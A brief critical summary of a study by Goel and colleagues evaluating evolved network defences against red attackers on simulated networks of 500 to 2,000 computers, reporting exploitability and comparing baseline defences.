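On simulated networks of 500 computers, Goel and colleagues calculated red's best response exactly and found the optimal defence by checking every possible choice of links. Red succeeded 86.40% of the time against the evolved defence and 86.32% against the optimal one, so the exploitability was 0.08 percentage points. This value is exact, whereas trained opponents give only a lower bound. But they report no results for a weaker defence on these networks, so it is unclear how hard it was to get this close to the optimum.

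The exact calculation was not feasible for networks of 1,000 and 2,000 computers, where the evolved defence held a learned attacker to 45.8% and 37.8% respectively. Removing the most damaging link one at a time held it to 51.2% and 43.6%, and an evolutionary search that kept only the highest-scoring plans did almost as well as the full method. Goel and colleagues did not test a defence evolved against an attacker model that had stopped learning, so the results don't show how much co-evolution contributed.
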